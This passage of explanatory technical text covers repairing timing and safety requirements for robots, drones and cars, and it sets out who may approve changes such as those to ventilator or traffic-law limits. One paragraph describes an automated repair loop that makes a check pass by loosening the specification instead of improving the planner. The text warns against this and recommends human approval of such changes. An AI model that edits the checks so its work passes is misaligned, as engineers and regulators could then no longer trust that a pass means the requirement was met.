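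| Original requirement | 2 s | 8 s | – |
| Calculation by hand | 3.75 s | 8 s | – |
| Solver with steps of 0.2 s | 13.8 s | 6.2 s | 1.07 s |
| Malik's method | 16.6 s | 8 s | 0.0002 s |

The solver's repair shortened the stay, which may defeat the purpose of the task. Its planned path also went 5 millimetres outside the region between two time steps, so it broke even the relaxed requirement. Malik's repair kept the full stay and was much faster to compute, but its deadline was more than four times as long as necessary. An engineer who accepted it without question would allow the robot to be very slow.

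### What "repair not found" means

Malik's method guarantees that a repaired requirement is achievable, provided a controller can follow the assumed motion. But a repair may still exist when the method reports "repair not found". In a task with two targets, the method failed when allowed only one attempt, but extending two deadlines in turn solved the problem.

The method may reject the original requirement even when it is achievable. Malik tested 1,000 random starting states for a drone, of which 895 allowed it to meet its deadline. The method wrongly rejected about 44% of those 895 and accepted none of the other 105. To show that a requirement is impossible, an engineer therefore needs a separate argument, such as the calculation of how far the robot can travel in 2 seconds.

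A negative answer means more in Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, but it answers a different question. Their method asks how far to relax a time limit so that an existing system meets it. For example, an elevator may have to arrive within 30 seconds of a call, but after its main motor fails, the backup motor may only be able to guarantee 60. The method finds the new limit as follows:

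1. A model checker, a tool that searches a finite model of the system for violations, looks for a run that misses the deadline.
2. The method extends the deadline just enough for that run to meet it.
3. It repeats both steps until the model checker finds no more violations.

The deadline is extended only when some run of the model needs more time, so the final deadline is the shortest that the system can always meet. This assumes that the model checker covers long enough runs, and the user has to choose that length.

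Andrew and colleagues applied the method to a model of a robot that searches for food and should return to its resting place within 3 time units. The method showed that no deadline would work, because the robot could alternate forever between scanning the area and moving towards food. This exposed a mistake in the model, since a real robot's battery would run out. The researchers added a battery and a rule that sends the robot home when the charge is low. The method then extended the deadline from 3 to 20 time units in four rounds.

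"No weakening exists" therefore means that changing this one time limit cannot make the requirement true of this model. A different controller can still succeed, as the improved robot does. The new limit of 20 also does not prove that 3 was impossible, because a better search strategy might bring the robot home sooner.

### Who may change the requirement?

A loop that can edit both the program and the specification can always make the check pass by loosening the specification. In the speeding example, a car reaches 90 km/h under a limit of 60. Changing the rule to "speed < 91" raises the robustness from −30 to 1 without changing how the car drives. For a search that counts a pass as success, this edit is much easier to find than a better planner.

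The repair loop should only propose changes to the specification and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the requirement. It also helps to run the old program against the new specification. If the old program passes, the new rule alone was enough to remove the violation, and somebody has to justify that rule on its merits.

Who can approve a change depends on where the requirement comes from.

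| Requirement | Source | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| A car must stay more than 0.1 metres from other objects | FixDrive's definition of "no collision" | The engineers |
| A drone must finish each control loop within 12 milliseconds | The drone's design | The engineers, if the drone still flies safely |
| A car less than 3.5 metres from the line must stop on yellow | *LawBreaker*'s translation of Article 38 | The engineers, if the formula still matches the law |
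| A ventilator must run for 120 minutes after a power failure | Medical regulation | The regulator |
| A car must not exceed 30 km/h in fog | Article 46 of China's traffic regulations | The government |

The drone and ventilator requirements come from case studies that Andrew and colleagues examined, in which their method could relax 124 of 419 requirements. If a worn battery lasts only 90 minutes, the method can lower the ventilator's limit from 120 minutes to 90. The manufacturer then knows exactly how far the ventilator falls short, but the change does not make the ventilator legal to use.

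The same distinction applies to traffic laws. An engineer may correct a formula that misstates the law, but cannot relax the law just because a car has trouble obeying it. Suppose a traffic light turns yellow when a car is 10 metres from the stop line and travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop, so no controller can stop it before the line. The requirement was achievable earlier in the drive, though, because the car could have stopped in time if it had approached at 36 km/h or less. The engineer can therefore repair the program by making the car slow down before the junction.
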